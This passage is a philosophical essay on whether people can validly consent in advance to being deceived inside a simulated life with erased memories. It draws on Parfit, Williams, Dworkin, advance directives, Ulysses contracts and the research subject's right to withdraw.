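The natural reply is that the entrant had both knowledge and power when they signed. In a footnote on advance agreement, Korsgaard accepts that a patient can tell a doctor, "don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask", but regards this as agreeing to remain uninformed, not to be deceived. If the patient later asks anyway, they can't be certain that the answer is true. Korsgaard also wonders whether someone who agrees to be lied to in general will still trust the other person. Both difficulties arise because the person remembers the agreement, which the entrant will have forgotten.

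Derek Parfit used the possibility of consenting to a lie and then forgetting it to argue against Korsgaard and O'Neill. His lecture *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), which he later developed in his book *On What Matters* (*Parfit, Humanity and Consent*, 2011), describes a case called Deadly Knowledge. You ask Parfit whether Grey committed a murder. Unless he lies, you will realize that Grey did it, you will be unable to hide this from Grey, and Grey will kill you too. Parfit can't ask your permission to lie without making the lie impossible. He calls this "a merely technical problem". If you could make yourself lose particular memories, you could consent to the lie and then forget the conversation. He says he would be "a moral idiot" to think that his lie was wrong because you lack this ability.

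Parfit introduced selective forgetting to make a point about ordinary lies, but someone who enters a simulated life actually does it. A Kantian could still object that the person must consent while they are being deceived, since that is when the deceiver uses their reason. Parfit would answer that people often bind themselves in advance. Before anaesthetics, patients agreed to be held down during surgery, knowing they might beg the surgeon to stop. It is hard to believe the surgeon wronged them by continuing.

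People can consent in advance to a deception. But the lie in Deadly Knowledge saves the life of the person who hears it, whereas the long study mostly benefits researchers. To separate the acceptable cases from the others, Parfit proposes that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally have given unconditional consent in advance, meaning consent they cannot later withdraw.

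He gives the example of an earthquake that traps you and a stranger in wreckage, where rescuers can save either the stranger's life or your leg. You could rationally tell them to save the stranger even if you later change your mind, because changing your mind would not make losing the leg much worse. But people could seldom rationally agree in advance to sex that they would refuse at the time, because whether someone consents at the time greatly affects what the act is.

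The short visit is closer to the earthquake, since a pleasant weekend in a village is much the same whether or not the visitor would have agreed to each moment of it. The long study may be closer to sex. If the volunteer's spouse or some of their friends work for the researchers, the deception changes what those relationships are. A study without such insiders would be easier to defend.

Parfit's principle concerns what people could rationally agree to if they knew all the relevant facts, so it cannot establish that a particular person is willing. As Um points out, researchers can't know this unless they ask. Parfit also grants that when an act affects only one person, we may think their own choice should decide, even if it is irrational. A reviewer therefore needs the entrant's actual agreement, and should also check that it makes sense given the rest of their plans. According to the Stanford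 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Kantians think people cannot share an aim if pursuing it would defeat another aim they are unwilling to give up. For instance, a volunteer who intends to raise a daughter outside the simulation cannot coherently agree to stay inside it for her whole childhood.

O'Neill's version of the objection is more permissive about this kind of agreement than Korsgaard's. Kahn explains that O'Neill requires only that people be able to consent to the fundamental principles behind an action, so the small deceptions in a surprise party are harmless. The operator of the short visit could say that the fundamental plan is to give the visitor the holiday they asked for. Kahn admits that this reasoning might seem like sophistry, and it would be hard to call thirty years of false belief a minor part of the long study.

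O'Neill also looks at the circumstances in which people agree. Someone who hands over their wallet at gunpoint has not meaningfully consented. Dainton expects that many people will enter simulations because they are dissatisfied with their lives outside. Reviewers need not turn them all away, since people take ordinary holidays for the same reason. But a reviewer should worry if the volunteers for the long study are mostly people in debt.

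### Whether an invited deception wrongs anyone

One reply to Korsgaard is that deception is wrong only when it violates a right, and that people can waive their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain. They prevent him from choosing whether to help them, which on Korsgaard's account looks like treating him merely as a means, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. The encyclopedia attributes to Papadaki a possible revision, on which the hikers act wrongly only if the stranger has a right to make that choice.

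*Never Merely as a Means* draws a related distinction between duties that depend on the other person's consent and duties that do not. If the duty not to deceive depends on consent, the entrant can release the operator from it. People seem to treat it this way in games of bluff, where players who have agreed to the rules have no complaint when someone bluffs them. The agreement in such cases is usually tacit, which leaves room for dispute. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (2023) discusses the objection that people in negotiations never expressly consent to being lied to, but the entrant gives that consent in writing.

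Herrera argues that if subjects have knowingly given up their claim to be told everything, "deception per se is no longer involved". He compares them to patients who accept an anaesthetic, giving up some control for an end they share. He also finds it oddly paternalistic of Kantians to forbid such consent. The charge of paternalism is fair, but his claim that no deception is involved goes too far. The operator deliberately planted false beliefs in the simulated self, and that is deception even if the entrant has excused it. The comparison with anaesthesia is also imperfect, because a patient under anaesthetic does nothing, while the simulated self may make major decisions, such as getting married.

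### Not knowing the lie and not knowing the life

Subjects who consent to authorized deception in a psychology study agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception will be. A person entering a simulated life knows in advance which of their beliefs will be false, but not what will happen while they hold it.

In the psychology experiment, the researcher knows the missing fact and withholds it, so the subject has to trust the researcher's judgement about what matters. This kind of ignorance is more suspicious because the researcher could exploit it, but it is also easier to check, since a committee or a trusted relative can learn the secret and decide whether the subject would mind. In an active simulation, nobody knows what will happen, so nobody can hide it from the entrant or check it on their behalf.

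Under Wendler's test, an entrant's ignorance matters if the missing facts would have changed their decision. Knowing that a simulated daughter will die at six would deter many volunteers.

This does not make the entrant's consent worthless. People emigrate, enlist and marry without knowing what will happen, and we don't usually think their agreement was void. But an emigrant who hates the new country knows they chose to move and can try to go home, whereas the simulated self doesn't know a choice was made. Ignorance of events is therefore the more serious problem for consent to a simulated life, and it gets worse the longer the stay. Few unexpected things can happen in two days, and the visitor will soon be back to deal with them.

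An operator can reduce this ignorance in ways that a country receiving emigrants cannot. It can design a world in which no child dies, or promise to stop the simulation before anyone tortures the entrant. It could also offer a passive simulation and let the entrant read the script. But Dainton thinks that a passive simulation cannot be truly communal, because its subjects cannot affect one another. So the entrant could not both know everything that will happen and have real company. In a passive simulation, the entrant would also wrongly believe that they were making their own decisions, and the operator would have to disclose this.

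Saad is more hopeful about consent, suggesting that simulated testing could be ethically better than testing outside a simulation partly "by enabling participant consent". But most of the detailed discussion covers other advantages, such as using unconscious simulated subjects in trials that involve deliberate exposure to a pathogen. Unconscious subjects don't need to consent, so this example doesn't show how simulation could make consent possible.

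With reliable memory erasure, Milgram could have told people that the shocks in his obedience experiment were fake, let them refuse, erased that conversation from the memories of those who agreed, and then run the experiment on them. This is probably the best scientific argument for combining prior consent with erasure. It supports deceiving someone for an hour in a simulated laboratory much more clearly than for thirty years in a simulated country.

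### What the operator must disclose

Since the operator cannot tell the entrant what will happen in an active simulation, it has to disclose the limits on what can happen.

| The entrant must know | Short visit | Long study |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two days outside, and how long they will seem | Thirty years, and the volunteer's likely health on leaving |
| Worst expected suffering | Whether the weekend can include injury, bereavement or battle | The worst illness, loss and violence that the operator will allow, and how likely they are |
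| Who else is inside | Whether the villagers are conscious | Which companions are conscious, whether they agreed to be there, and whether any work for the researchers |
| How it can end | What happens if the visitor dies inside or the machine fails | The same, and whether the researchers can stop early or extend the study |
| What the operator restores | The visitor's old memories, with the weekend kept | The volunteer's old memories, with thirty years of new ones, and what becomes of the artificial personality |

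The length of a simulation needs two figures, one for time inside it and one for time outside, because the two need not match. Dainton quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. A living brain could not run nearly that fast, but if the operator could speed up experience even slightly, or make it seem longer, "two days" would be a misleading description.

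The entrant needs to know the worst suffering they could face, because a simulation that is pleasant for 29 years and horrifying for one could still be excellent on average. The consent form should also state that the simulated self will not have the comfort of knowing that the horrors are artificial.

Korsgaard's argument suggests that entrants should also be told the operator's purpose. She objects that deceived people can't choose whether to contribute to the deceiver's ends. Entrants can make that choice, but only if they know what the study is for and who will use the results.

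An operator who disclosed all this would easily meet one common restriction. Oklahoma State University tells its researchers not to deceive subjects about anything that would affect their willingness to participate, and the operator has not yet deceived the entrant about anything when they sign. The university also limits deceptive studies to minimal risk. The short visit might meet that limit if the operator had already shown that the erasure was safe, which is a large assumption. The visit's risks must be compared with those of daily life now, not those of the life the visitor believes they are living. The operator could therefore use a quiet village as the setting, but not the Battle of Waterloo. Nor could the operator excuse pulling a visitor's tooth without an anaesthetic as an everyday risk, even though a typical person in 1810 might have had this done.

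The long study involves far more than minimal risk. Its researchers could reply that the minimal-risk limit protects people who cannot weigh a risk because someone is hiding it, whereas their volunteer has seen everything. Medical researchers already expose informed volunteers to more than minimal risk. This is a good reply for dangers the volunteer can weigh beforehand, such as brain damage or lost years with their family.

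The case for prior consent is much weaker when the deception causes severe distress. People who know they are in an experiment can remind themselves of this when they become upset, and can ask to leave. Milgram's subjects trembled and sweated, and Teachers College, Columbia University, calls the harm they suffered "no longer acceptable" in its guidance to researchers. Yet even they knew they were in a laboratory, which a simulated self grieving for a child does not. Having read about the possibility twenty years earlier does not help that person.

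A reviewer could therefore approve the short visit, as long as the erasure is safe and the operator leaves out the battles. For the long study, even the fullest prior consent is not enough. The operator would also have to limit how much distress the simulated self can suffer, and monitor it throughout the thirty years.

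## Whose consent it is once the memories are gone

A volunteer for the long study signs the consent form, and soon afterwards someone with the volunteer's brain wakes up in a simulated town with a different name and past. If they are the same person, the volunteer has given ordinary consent to something that will happen to them. If they are different people, the operator is deceiving someone who never agreed to it, and the volunteer's signature no more permits that than a man's signature permits a surgeon to operate on his brother.

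People sometimes consent for others, as parents do for young children, but they have much less authority over someone else than over themselves. So the entrant's consent covers the simulated self only if the simulated self is the entrant, or is close enough to the entrant to be bound by their decision. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person at two different times, and the reviewer will reach conflicting answers depending on which theory they apply.

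### What the simulated self shares with the entrant

The easiest theory to apply is that a person goes wherever their body, or at least their brain, goes. In a hard simulation, the entrant's own brain produces the experience throughout, so the simulated self is the entrant whatever the operator does to their memories. If an operator copied the entrant's mind into a soft simulation, which runs without a brain, on this theory the entrant would stay behind. The rest of this section assumes a hard simulation.

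A second theory bases personal identity entirely on consciousness. In a note, Dainton refers to his own account of this kind, on which people can survive sudden and radical changes of memory. Roughly, a person continues to exist as long as the same stream of experience continues, which it can do even if they forget their own name. Dreamless sleep interrupts the stream, so a theory of this kind also has to count the capacity for consciousness as enough for survival. The simulated self would then be the same person as the entrant as long as the brain kept that capacity during the erasure.

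Other philosophers base personal identity on memory and character. John Locke, who began the modern debate in the 17th century, tied it to memory. Parfit (1973) reports in *Later selves and moral principles* that Locke thought people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten, a view the philosopher Peter Geach found "morally repugnant". Someone who agrees with Locke would presumably also think that people are not bound by agreements they have forgotten.

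The short visit shows why memory alone can't determine who is the same person. The visitor signs on Friday, spends Saturday in 1810 with no memory of signing, and on Monday remembers both days. If identity depends on memory alone, Monday's person is the same as both Friday's and Saturday's, but Saturday's person is not the same as Friday's, which is a contradiction. Thomas Reid made the same objection to Locke in the 18th century, with the example of an old general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten the boyhood flogging that the officer remembered.

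Parfit avoids the contradiction by separating two relations. *Connectedness* comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the later action. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. A woman may remember nothing about a particular day twenty years ago and still be continuous with the person she was then, because every day since then, she has remembered the day before.

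Ordinary forgetting leaves the chain of psychological continuity intact, but replacing a person's psychology breaks it at once. The simulated self has none of the entrant's memories or plans and perhaps none of their character. They may still speak English, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, does not count abilities such as speaking or swimming as *distinctive* links, since nearly everyone has them. Restoring the entrant's memories afterwards does not repair the chain. Parfit points out that two people can each be continuous with a third without being continuous with each other. In the same way, the person who leaves the simulation can be continuous with both the entrant and the simulated self, although those two have almost nothing in common.

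An operator might try to preserve the chain of memories by erasing a little each day for a year, so that the entrant always remembers yesterday. The entrant would then keep continuity despite losing their entire past. Parfit considers a quicker version, in which he will lose all his present memories and in two days will remember only the day before. He thinks most people would deeply regret this, and concludes that connectedness matters as well as continuity. Slow erasure might therefore count as survival under a definition based on continuity, yet remove much of what people want from survival.

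### Fear of pain one will not remember

The psychological theory is most convincing when someone else goes into the machine. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) begins with such a case, in which a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Before the exchange, each must choose, on selfish grounds, which of the resulting people the experimenter should give $100,000 and which he should torture. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, and it does. That person remembers making the choice and is delighted with it, so A and B seem to have swapped bodies.

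Williams then describes the same events to the victim. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, then that you will have forgotten everything else, then that you will have false memories, and finally that those memories will match another living person's. None of these additions is any comfort. Williams thinks you should still be afraid, because what people remember about the past doesn't affect whether they feel pain.

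Williams breaks the change into six stages, from simple amnesia to the full exchange, and can't find one at which the victim's fear stops making sense. At the third stage, the victim has a new character and memories that match no real person's life. The long study does almost exactly this to its volunteers. If Williams is right, it makes sense for a volunteer to fear the simulated self's toothache, and so the volunteer can presumably accept it too.

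Williams is much less sure than this suggests. He finds both ways of telling the story convincing, and it disturbs him that he cannot say which choice would be wise. In the end he suggests that a selfish A should let the person with B's body have the pain, but he calls his reasoning "rather shaky" and admits the choice would be risky. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* disputes his second argument, along with Jeff McMahan's more recent defence of the view that physical continuity is part of what matters in our concern for our own future.

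Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on the difference between the two tellings. Imagining the case from the inside seems to support bodily continuity, while imagining it from the outside seems to support psychological continuity. This difference matters for consent forms, which usually address the reader as "you". Telling a volunteer that "you will live in the town for thirty years" assumes that the volunteer will be the person living there. Williams concedes that his torturer's "you" is not very neutral. A reviewer could ask the operator to add that someone with the volunteer's brain, who remembers nothing of the volunteer's life, will live in the town for thirty years. A volunteer who would sign one version but not the other has not yet decided what they are agreeing to.

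The argument also works better for pain than for other kinds of suffering. Williams notes that someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain top if they will lose the phobia before they get there. Torture hurts whatever the victim believes, but grief, shame and loneliness depend heavily on belief and character, and they probably make up most of the misery in thirty years of ordinary life. A replacement psychology can also add fears, so an atheist might spend decades in the simulation dreading hell. Entrants therefore can't judge how bad the simulated life will be by imagining how they would feel about it now, and the operator should tell them what the simulated self will be afraid of.

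Entrants may also fear the change itself. Four years before Nozick published his experience machine thought experiment, Williams remarked that someone might well refuse to be attached to a machine that supplied highly pleasurable experiences for life. He also remarked that many people find the prospect of contented madness appalling. Making the simulation pleasant would not remove this objection.

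### Signing for a later self

Parfit thinks "is it the same person?" is often the wrong question. He compares people with nations. After the Norman Conquest it may be unclear whether the same nation survived in England, but someone who knows what happened to its people and institutions has nothing further to discover. He suggests that when a person's links to their past become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, and that some of the moral ties between them may weaken too.

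Parfit's example of promising applies to the consent form. Someone can promise to help "you, and all your later selves", and the promise will still hold when the other person has changed. But if someone promises that "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", Parfit thinks it plausible to reply that "I can only bind my present self". An entrant who agrees to the deception is like the person making the second promise, because they are signing for someone they will have almost nothing in common with. The more the operator erases, the less it can rely on that signature. But if the operator promises the entrant and all their later selves that it will limit the suffering in the simulation, it remains bound by that promise however much it erases.

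In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares future selves to future generations, because we can harm them and they have no vote. He describes a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. The boy treats his older self somewhat as he might treat a friend's elderly parents. Parfit concludes that people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, and that other people may step in to prevent great harm of this kind.

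On this view, the entrant is more like the simulated self's guardian than a patient agreeing to their own treatment. Guardians have limited powers. In the United States, for example, parents ordinarily cannot enroll a healthy child in a study that offers the child no benefit unless the risk is minimal. A guardian could perhaps consent on someone's behalf to a quiet weekend in a simulated village, but not to thirty years of deception for research.

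Payment also becomes harder to justify. If the volunteer and the simulated self are one person, a large fee collected on leaving compensates the person who bore the hardship. Parfit suggests that when a child suffers for the sake of benefits in adult life, those benefits may not compensate the child if the connection between child and adult is weak enough. He adds that benefits to one person can still *outweigh* another's burden without compensating for it. Researchers could argue that their findings outweigh the simulated self's hardships, but that argument doesn't depend on the volunteer's consent, and they could make it about someone they had kidnapped.

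Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes these moral conclusions more plausible. He also accepts that a loss of connectedness can be welcome, and imagines hypnosis that rids him of his laziness, his fear of flying and all memories of a wretched life. An entrant might look forward to becoming braver and kinder in the simulation. That is a good reason to want the change, but it doesn't give the entrant more authority over what happens to the braver, kinder person.

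### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors already have to decide how far an earlier self can bind a later one. In an advance directive, a competent person leaves instructions for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox view that others should follow the directive if there is one. Otherwise they should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and consider the patient's interests in general terms only if they can't. The entry also gives the hard case of a woman who prizes her intellect and declares that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, and she enjoys gardening and listening to music.

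Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, sides with the earlier self. He argues that autonomy matters because it allows people to shape a whole life according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the popular view that we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they think they shouldn't and give up treatment so that others can have it. In his view, someone with severe dementia has lost the ability to shape their life in this way, but their earlier self had it and could use it to decide how their life should end. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*. He accepts its "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that their directive refuses, respect for their autonomy requires doctors to deny it, although doctors may have other reasons to provide it.

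All this assumes that the patient is still the person who wrote the directive. Dworkin believes this, and admits he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he were wrong. Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, argues that if identity depends on psychological continuity, the patient with dementia is a different person, and following the directive violates that person's autonomy.

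Other critics make their case without claiming that the person before and the person after are two different people. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues, against Dworkin, that we respect someone's autonomy only by honoring their current desires.

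In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska argues that some patients with dementia keep the capacity for autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's version of that capacity combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability while leaving the first. A woman whose short-term memory has failed may be unable to run her own affairs but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks that caring this way is enough to give her present interests authority, and that other people can help her act on them.

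### Where the comparison with dementia fails

Unlike the patients in Dworkin's argument, the simulated self doesn't have dementia. They hold down a job, weigh evidence and bring up children, so they have every ability that Dworkin and Jaworska argue about. An operator therefore can't rely on Dworkin's argument to support the entrant's decision.

Dworkin also thinks that a competent person can overrule their own earlier decision. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document saying he must not be given a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while of sound mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled the next day. Dworkin would refuse only if the man were deranged when he asked. A simulated self who wanted to leave would be like the Witness of sound mind, so even Dworkin, one of the strongest defenders of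 earlier decisions, would probably let them go.

The simulated self does not ask to leave because they don't know there is anywhere to go. The operator has hidden the agreement from the only person who could revoke it, so that person's silence is not evidence that they accept it. Dworkin's condition for following an earlier decision is that the person didn't change their mind while still competent. An operator could say that the simulated self hasn't, but unlike the Witness, who knows about his document and can tear it up, they don't know there is an agreement to reconsider. This is one reason to ask instead what the simulated self would choose if told the truth, a condition called *subjunctive consent*.

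The operator might still draw on Dworkin's suggestion that patients may have lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices are "radically discontinuous with the values of" their earlier lives. Many simulated selves make choices like that. But Dworkin qualifies the suggestion with "perhaps", and he is discussing people with dementia. People can also break with their earlier values without losing the ability to make decisions, as when a gangster becomes a monk.

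The simulated self can also be wronged in ways that a severely impaired patient perhaps cannot be. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes the view that it is "nonsense" to claim that privacy and dignity affect the well-being of many such patients. Even if this is true, most competent people would mind very much if they discovered that researchers had watched their marriage for thirty years.

The return of the volunteer's memories is more favorable to the operator. Dementia is usually permanent, but the volunteer will again remember why they signed, and may be glad they did. They resemble a deranged Jehovah's Witness who will recover tomorrow. Dworkin would withhold blood from that man, knowing he would later be horrified to have received it. But he thinks the later horror matters only because it confirms that the man had not changed his mind while competent. Such horror would not justify refusing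 blood to a Witness of sound mind, so an operator can't use the volunteer's later gratitude to justify keeping a competent simulated self inside.

The reason for the agreement matters too. People write directives because they expect an illness they did not choose, and they usually want to keep some control over their own lives. An entrant who has always wanted to live in another century could also appeal to that control, because the simulated life is part of the life they want to have led. Dworkin's argument gives much less support to a volunteer who mainly needs the money.

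### Agreeing to distress one will not recall

Patients validly agree to distress they won't remember. Doctors often give people having a colonoscopy a sedative such as midazolam, which can leave them awake enough to follow instructions but unable to recall much afterwards. Some groan or complain during the procedure and later describe it as painless. In the early 20th century, doctors offered women in labour "twilight sleep", a combination of morphine and scopolamine. Many screamed and thrashed, and staff sometimes tied them down. The women remembered very little of it, and some later campaigned for the method.

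An operator might ask why people who can agree to this can't agree to a simulated life. The main difference is that these drugs mostly prevent new memories from forming and leave old ones in place. Colonoscopy patients may be groggy, but they generally know who they are, why they are in hospital and that they agreed to come, and they can ask the doctor to stop, so there is little doubt that their consent is their own. They later forget the procedure, whereas the simulated self can't remember the agreement during the simulation.

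Forgetting the agreement during the experience is worse for consent than forgetting the experience afterwards, because the simulated self, unlike a sedated patient, can't think of the pain as something they chose. Sedation is therefore a good precedent for agreeing to forget an experience afterwards, but a poor one for agreeing not to understand it at the time. Sedation also differs in that it usually lasts less than an hour and is for the patient's own benefit.

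Sedation also shows that later reports may be poor evidence of what happened. If an operator erased volunteers' memories of the simulated life when it ended, they could all honestly report no suffering even if they had suffered. A reviewer should give those reports no more weight than a sedated colonoscopy patient's assurance that the procedure didn't hurt, and should ask for records of how the simulated self behaved at the time.

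### Four kinds of erasure

How far the theories disagree depends on how much the operator erases and whether the entrant gets it back. In a *partial* erasure, the operator removes the memory of the agreement and anything else that would reveal the simulation, but leaves most of the entrant's past, character and values. In a *total* erasure, the operator replaces the entrant's whole psychology. In every case in the table, the brain stays capable of consciousness throughout, and the person who leaves remembers the simulated life.

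It also assumes that restored memories are real memories. Williams supports this by imagining that the information in a man's brain is stored in a device while the brain is repaired, and then put back. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man could not have his old memories again. Getting them back this way would differ from learning about his past from a diary.

| Does the entrant's consent reach the simulated self? | Psychological continuity | Continuity of consciousness | Same body or brain |
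|---|---|---|---|
| Partial erasure, memories restored | Yes, since most of the links remain | Yes | Yes |
| Partial erasure, memories lost | Yes at first, but less clearly as a long stay weakens the remaining links | Yes, if the entrant also accepted the permanent loss | Yes, on the same condition |
| Total erasure, memories restored | No, although the person who leaves is continuous with both | Yes | Yes |
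| Total erasure, memories lost | No, and the entrant never comes back | Yes, if the entrant agreed to lose their whole past | Yes, on the same condition |

The last two columns agree throughout because, on those theories, the entrant remains the same person after losing their memories, though the loss affects how much they give up. The columns would differ if the operator had to shut the brain down completely and restart it, because the brain would be the same but the capacity for consciousness might have lapsed in between.

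Both the short visit and the long study involve total erasure, with the memories restored at the end. On the psychological theory, one person then acquires the memories and characters of two. Parfit discusses a similar case that he calls *fusion*. In his example, a socialist who loves Wagner merges with a conservative who hates him, and the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". The new person is neither of the original two, but Parfit denies that the original two should therefore regard fusion as equivalent to death. He says that fusions, like marriages, could be great successes or disasters.

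The visitor's fusion is very uneven, because a weekend of memories is added to a lifetime of them. The person who goes back to work on Monday is the visitor in all but the strictest sense. Even if the villager in the simulation was somebody else, that villager had two pleasant days, which the visitor remembers fondly. The short visit therefore looks acceptable on all three theories. In the long study, a volunteer who went in at thirty has thirty years of each life to combine. If they signed the agreement as an atheist and spent the simulation as a parish priest, nobody can say in advance which outlook will prevail, or whether the person who leaves will endorse the agreement.

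Total erasure without restoration is the hardest to approve. On the psychological theory, the entrant has agreed to something close to death, and a stranger who had no say gets their body. The other two theories are less bleak, but even on these the entrant permanently loses everyone they have known. Someone with a wretched enough past might want that, but it would be a strange thing for researchers to ask.

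A reviewer can't settle whether the simulated self is the entrant by writing a theory of identity into the rules. Williams says that lawyers can decide by convention who owns a piece of property after a bewildering series of changes, but that a convention makes no sense as an answer to someone who wants to know whether they will be the one in pain. It is safer to protect the simulated self as if they might be someone else. Protection that turns out to be unnecessary loses the study some data or money, but without it researchers may use someone for thirty years with only another person's consent.

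The reviewer can also ask the operator to erase less. A volunteer entering a simulated town much like their own could keep most of their values and many of their memories, and their consent would then cover the person inside on every theory in the table. This would work poorly for a study of Napoleonic England, because the volunteer would remember modern life.

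## Consent and withdrawal during the simulated life

People can normally leave a study whenever they like. In the United States, the Common Rule requires researchers to tell subjects that they may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Once a subject withdraws, researchers must stop interacting with them to collect data. Federal guidance, which Denner (2026) quotes in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, says this includes drawing blood and "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions", which covers most of what the operator of a simulated life does.

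The simulated self does not know there is a study, so they cannot leave it. Ordinary trials have milder versions of this problem. *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts* describes people in Tanzania, enrolled in preparation for an HIV vaccine trial, who believed they had to give a reason to withdraw. *Deliberately infecting healthy volunteers with malaria parasites* quotes a Kenyan community representative who thought that anyone who volunteered "must accept everything". Explaining the right to withdraw more clearly would help these people, but explaining it to the simulated self would end the deception.

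### Giving up the right to leave

Before the erasure, an operator might ask the entrant to waive the right to withdraw. Whether research subjects can do this depends partly on why they have the right. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, observe that almost every code of research ethics includes the right but that hardly anyone has tried to justify it.

They reject the idea that research requires "continual consent", as sex does. Their counterexample is a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel by June 1 or pay a penalty. By May he might be working only to avoid the penalty, but the contract is still fair. If every agreement needed continual consent, nobody could make a binding contract, so anyone who thinks research needs it has to show why.

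Schaefer and Wertheimer give five reasons for treating research differently. Researchers know much more about a study than their subjects do, and subjects can't reliably predict how burdensome they will find it. Researchers can protect themselves against dropouts by recruiting extra people, but a subject can't spread the risk by joining dozens of trials. Many studies involve people's bodies, which society protects more strictly than their property. Finally, the right to leave helps the public trust researchers.

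All five reasons apply to the long study, some of them more strongly than usual. The simulated self knows nothing about the research, and nobody can predict the burdens of an active simulation. A volunteer can't live thirty simulated lives so that the good and bad ones average out. The operator's equipment controls the volunteer's brain throughout. Public trust would suffer badly if people learned that researchers had kept someone inside a decade longer than that person would have wanted.

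The reasons against penalizing subjects who leave are weaker in some other studies, and Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether those subjects could agree to a penalty. They imagine a trial where treatment has ended and subjects only have to fill in questionnaires after one, six and twelve months. The study is worthless without the answers, so subjects pay a deposit and get it back when they finish. This seems reasonable, since nothing more is being done to their bodies and the questionnaires are unlikely to surprise them.

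Chwang's *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* defends waivers more firmly. His example is a study of a safe drug so expensive that the researcher can't afford to lose a single subject. Each subject must wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. If nobody may promise to keep the clip on, the study won't happen, even if everyone involved wants it to. Chwang argues that people should usually be free to trade away their rights, as someone does when they give up a Saturday lie-in to volunteer at a soup kitchen.

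The short visit is fairly close to this case. A visitor who waives the right to leave a quiet village before Monday has not given up much. But Chwang makes a possible exception for research that lasts for the rest of its subjects' lives and severely restricts what they can do, because joining it would be like selling oneself into slavery. Thirty years is less than a lifetime, and the volunteer can marry and change jobs inside the simulation, but they can't leave and don't know that they can't. Chwang thinks the main objection to research resembling slavery is that nobody should run it in the first place.

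The volunteer would also be waiving more than other subjects do, because an operator who enforced the waiver would be keeping a person inside the machine. Schaefer and Wertheimer assume that researchers can't physically force anyone to finish a trial. American courts seldom make people do what they promised, and usually order them to pay compensation instead. Even Chwang, who defends a complete waiver of the right to withdraw, expects a fine to often be the easiest way to enforce the agreement.

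Schaefer and Wertheimer also compare the right to withdraw with a minimum wage. If workers could agree to accept less, employers would require them to, and the minimum would protect nobody. Similarly, if reviewers accepted waivers of the right to withdraw from long simulations, researchers would probably include one in every proposal.

### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatrists sometimes use a *Ulysses contract*, or self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to compulsory treatment and instructs doctors to ignore any later refusal. The name comes from Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song and had his crew tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him however much he begged. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, patients can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

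In one research study, a psychiatric patient known as J.S. consented to take an experimental drug and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyers decided that his consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him from the study. Once he was back on his antipsychotic medication, he begged for another chance. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case from a *Hastings Center Report* article, *Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (1982).

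Although an operator could cite J.S. as someone harmed by the right to withdraw, letting him go was an easier mistake to correct than keeping him would have been. The researchers could in principle have enrolled him again, but they could not have given him back the time spent in a study he wanted to leave.

Many people with serious mental illness want to bind themselves in this way. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with the condition, 82 percent of whom favored the directives. Nearly nine in ten supporters gave their distorted thinking when unwell as a reason. Of the 65 people who rejected the directives, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about one in eighteen of those invited completed the survey, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

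The comparison with Ulysses contracts, like the one with dementia, fails for the long study because the simulated self will not be ill. Some ethicists want people who receive pig organs to give up the right to withdraw from lifelong monitoring, in case they pass on an animal virus. Denner objects on the same grounds that Ulysses contracts are for people who expect a period of impaired judgement, which organ recipients do not. The operator cannot use the infection argument either, because a volunteer who leaves the simulation early endangers nobody outside it.

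Some philosophers would enforce certain Ulysses contracts even against a competent refusal. *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) defends this by appealing to people's plans for their own future, and Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract*, also considers patients who are competent when they refuse. But unlike the simulated self, those patients usually know what they agreed to, as Ulysses did.

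*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a more exact test. The earlier decision has authority only if it expresses the person's surviving values better than their later decision does. A manic patient who gives away her savings may still value her family's security, and her earlier directive may express this better than what she says while manic. A volunteer's original agreement might also pass if a partial erasure left most of their values intact. But if an operator replaces all of someone's values, the original agreement could express the new ones only by luck.

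### The mailing-list proposals of 2000

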